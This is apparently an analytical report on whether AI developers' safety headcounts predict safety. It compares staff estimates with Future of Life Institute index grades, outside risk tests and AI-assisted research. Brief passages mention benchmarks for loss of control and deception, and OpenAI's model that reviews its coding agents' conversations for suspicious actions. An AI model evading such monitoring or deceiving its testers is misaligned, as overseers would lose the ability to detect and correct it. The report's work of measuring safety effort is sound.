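In China, compliance staff may have more influence over a launch than alignment researchers. Regulators can suspend a service, remove it from app stores or fine the company up to 5% of its turnover, according to the index. A compliance officer who warns that a model will fail its filing therefore has a strong argument for delay. An alignment researcher worried about deception has less legal backing, because no binding national rule explicitly covers frontier risks.

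Past decisions are better evidence of authority than an organisation chart. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly broken up its Preparedness team about a week earlier, so an analyst who followed only team names might have expected safety tests to have less influence.

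The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, which Concordia AI covered in September. If Z.ai did so because of its safety tests, its safety staff had some influence on the timing. But limited computing power or a wish to serve paying customers first could also explain the staged release.

### Staffing beside the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's expert panel grades companies in six areas. The overall score is the average of those grades, and 4.0 is an A. The table lists the summer 2026 grades next to the available middle counts. OpenAI's count includes some policy staff, and Z.ai's is the estimate for spring 2026, when the institute collected its evidence.

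| Developer | Safety staff | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | About 200 | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 10 to 30 | D | D- (0.88) | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | | D- | D- (0.87) | F | C- |
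| xAI | 2 to 4 | D | F (0.65) | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | | D | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

(The index's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, but its text gives a C+ for the same score.)

The three companies with a staff figure rank in the same order by headcount and by overall grade, but that order doesn't hold in every area. Z.ai has more safety staff than xAI but did worse on risk assessment. This was because xAI had published some evaluations, despite what one reviewer called "gaping holes", while Z.ai had published little that the panel could assess.

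"Current harms" is the area that comes closest to measuring results, since it covers safety benchmarks, safeguards and real incidents. Z.ai's grade there is one step below OpenAI's, although OpenAI has roughly 7 to 20 times as many safety staff. This doesn't show that Z.ai's staff are more productive, because lawsuits over self-harm and deaths counted against OpenAI, and a company with more users is more likely to face them. Reviewers also thought that passing the benchmarks showed little more than "basic functionality".

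### Why the grades can't show whether staff make models safer

The correlation between headcount and overall score for OpenAI, Z.ai and xAI is above 0.99 wherever Z.ai falls in its range, but it means very little. OpenAI is so far from the other two that the calculation is close to drawing a line through two points, which always fits. The three companies also rank in the same order on both measures, but this is weak evidence because it would happen by chance one time in six.

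Exact headcounts for all nine companies wouldn't settle the question either. If they showed a correlation of 0.5, the 95% range for the underlying correlation would run from about −0.25 to 0.87. An analyst would need about 29 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. That number would rise to about 60 if half the variation in the headcounts came from estimation errors.

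Other differences between the companies could explain a correlation. OpenAI is much larger than Z.ai and probably has more lawyers, so the number of lawyers might predict the grades just as well. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if a company hires safety staff after a scandal.

Another problem is that the grades partly measure how visible a company's safety staff are. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, for example, get credit for having dedicated teams. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company returned the institute's survey, which is the source of Z.ai's "10+". Published safety research also counts, so the same papers can raise both a company's grade and a headcount estimate based on author lists. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

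Having a safety team probably adds little to a company's score. One grade step is worth about 0.3 points, so moving up a step in one of the six areas adds 0.05 to the overall score. That is five times Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud, but it accounts for almost none of the 1.4-point gap between Z.ai and OpenAI.

Changes in the grades are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek's score fell from 1.02 in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition to 0.47 in the summer edition, but there is no evidence that the company lost safety staff. The summer edition added two indicators and a panel member, so a company's score could fall even if its practices stayed the same.

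### Independent tests of the models

Outside tests depend less on what a company chooses to disclose. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tests models from several countries for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. An early report from the platform, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found that the highest risk index rose over a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk. For DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, the cyberattack index rose early and then fell.

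Those falls suggest that the three companies improved their safeguards, but they don't show how many people did the work. One engineer applying a published method can greatly change a model's test results.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This could be because developers hired people to prevent jailbreaks but few to study misalignment, or because they staffed both fields equally and loss of control is the harder problem.

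In August, after launching a new version of the platform, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from the new version. Even a real increase wouldn't show that safety teams had shrunk or worked less, because a model becomes more dangerous if it gets much better at hacking while its safeguards stay the same.

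ByteDance created Seed's department in October, so none of these results reflect its work. Because training and testing a model takes months, the department may have little effect on test results before 2027.

In July 2025 CAICT, a state-backed Chinese think tank, evaluated two DeepSeek models, nine Qwen models and four GLM models. It rated one a "controllable" risk, three low and nine medium, but it anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI, so analysts can't match them to the companies' staff numbers. CAICT's newer benchmark, released in February 2026, adds deception and loss of control, AI Safety in China reported. Scores from it would be useful to compare with the narrow count if they were published with the models' names.

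### Work done by AI

AI tools weaken the link between the number of researchers and the amount of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers research and development in general, so the share for safety could be higher or lower.

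By a rough calculation, if AI does 26% of the work and supervising it takes no time, 20 researchers who spend all their time on the other 74% would do the work of 27, or 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). If supervision takes half of the time saved, the factor falls to 1.15 and they would do the work of 23.

Some safety work no longer needs a person for each task. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its models reviews the full conversations of its internal coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Reading all of them by hand would take a great many people, but OpenAI's headcount does not include the work the model does.

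A team of 20 in 2026 may therefore do more than a team of 20 did in 2024. Headcounts are also harder to compare between companies, because some have better models or more chips to run them on. It is better to report headcounts unadjusted and describe the use of AI separately than to multiply every headcount by 1.35. That figure describes one company in one month, and a model that helps with safety research may miss the same flaws as the model it is checking.

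### Why it is still worth counting people

Employing safety researchers requires more of a company than signing a pledge, because a team needs salaries, chips and managers' attention every month. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got some credit in the index for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic".

For a large company, salaries are the smallest part of what it gives up to staff safety work. If Seed's department had 35 people earning 2 million yuan a year each, their salaries would total about 70 million yuan, or $10 million. ByteDance had revenue of $120 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Wallstreetcn headline, so at that rate the salaries would be about 0.004% of annual revenue. The company gives up more by having scarce, skilled researchers work on safety instead of improving its next model.

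A headcount is also easier to track over time than most other measures, if the company keeps the same definition. A fall from 30 people to 10 would be worth investigating even if nobody knew exactly what the 30 had done.

Developers also need staff to respond when something goes wrong. Z.ai told the institute that it had held a live emergency drill within the past year and had tested returning to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours. Someone has to notice the problem, decide to switch versions and carry out the change. But even a large team can do this only on systems that the company controls, and a developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

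### Measures to report beside headcount

These measures cover most of what a headcount leaves out:

| Measure | Figure to report | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Share of chip-hours used for safety research and testing | Company figures, backed by former staff or details in papers |
| Authority | Who can delay a release, and how often they have done so | A published procedure and a documented delay |
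| Workload | Safety testers per major release | Staff figures and release dates |
| Results | Scores of successive models on the same tests | Named results from outside testers |
| AI assistance | Share of safety work led by AI | A company estimate that explains its method |

The measures may conflict. If Seed doubled its safety team and its next model did worse in outside tests, the new staff might have arrived too late to influence that model, or the model's abilities might have grown faster than its safeguards. An analyst could start by comparing the hiring dates with the date training ended, then check whether the safety team had asked for a delay.
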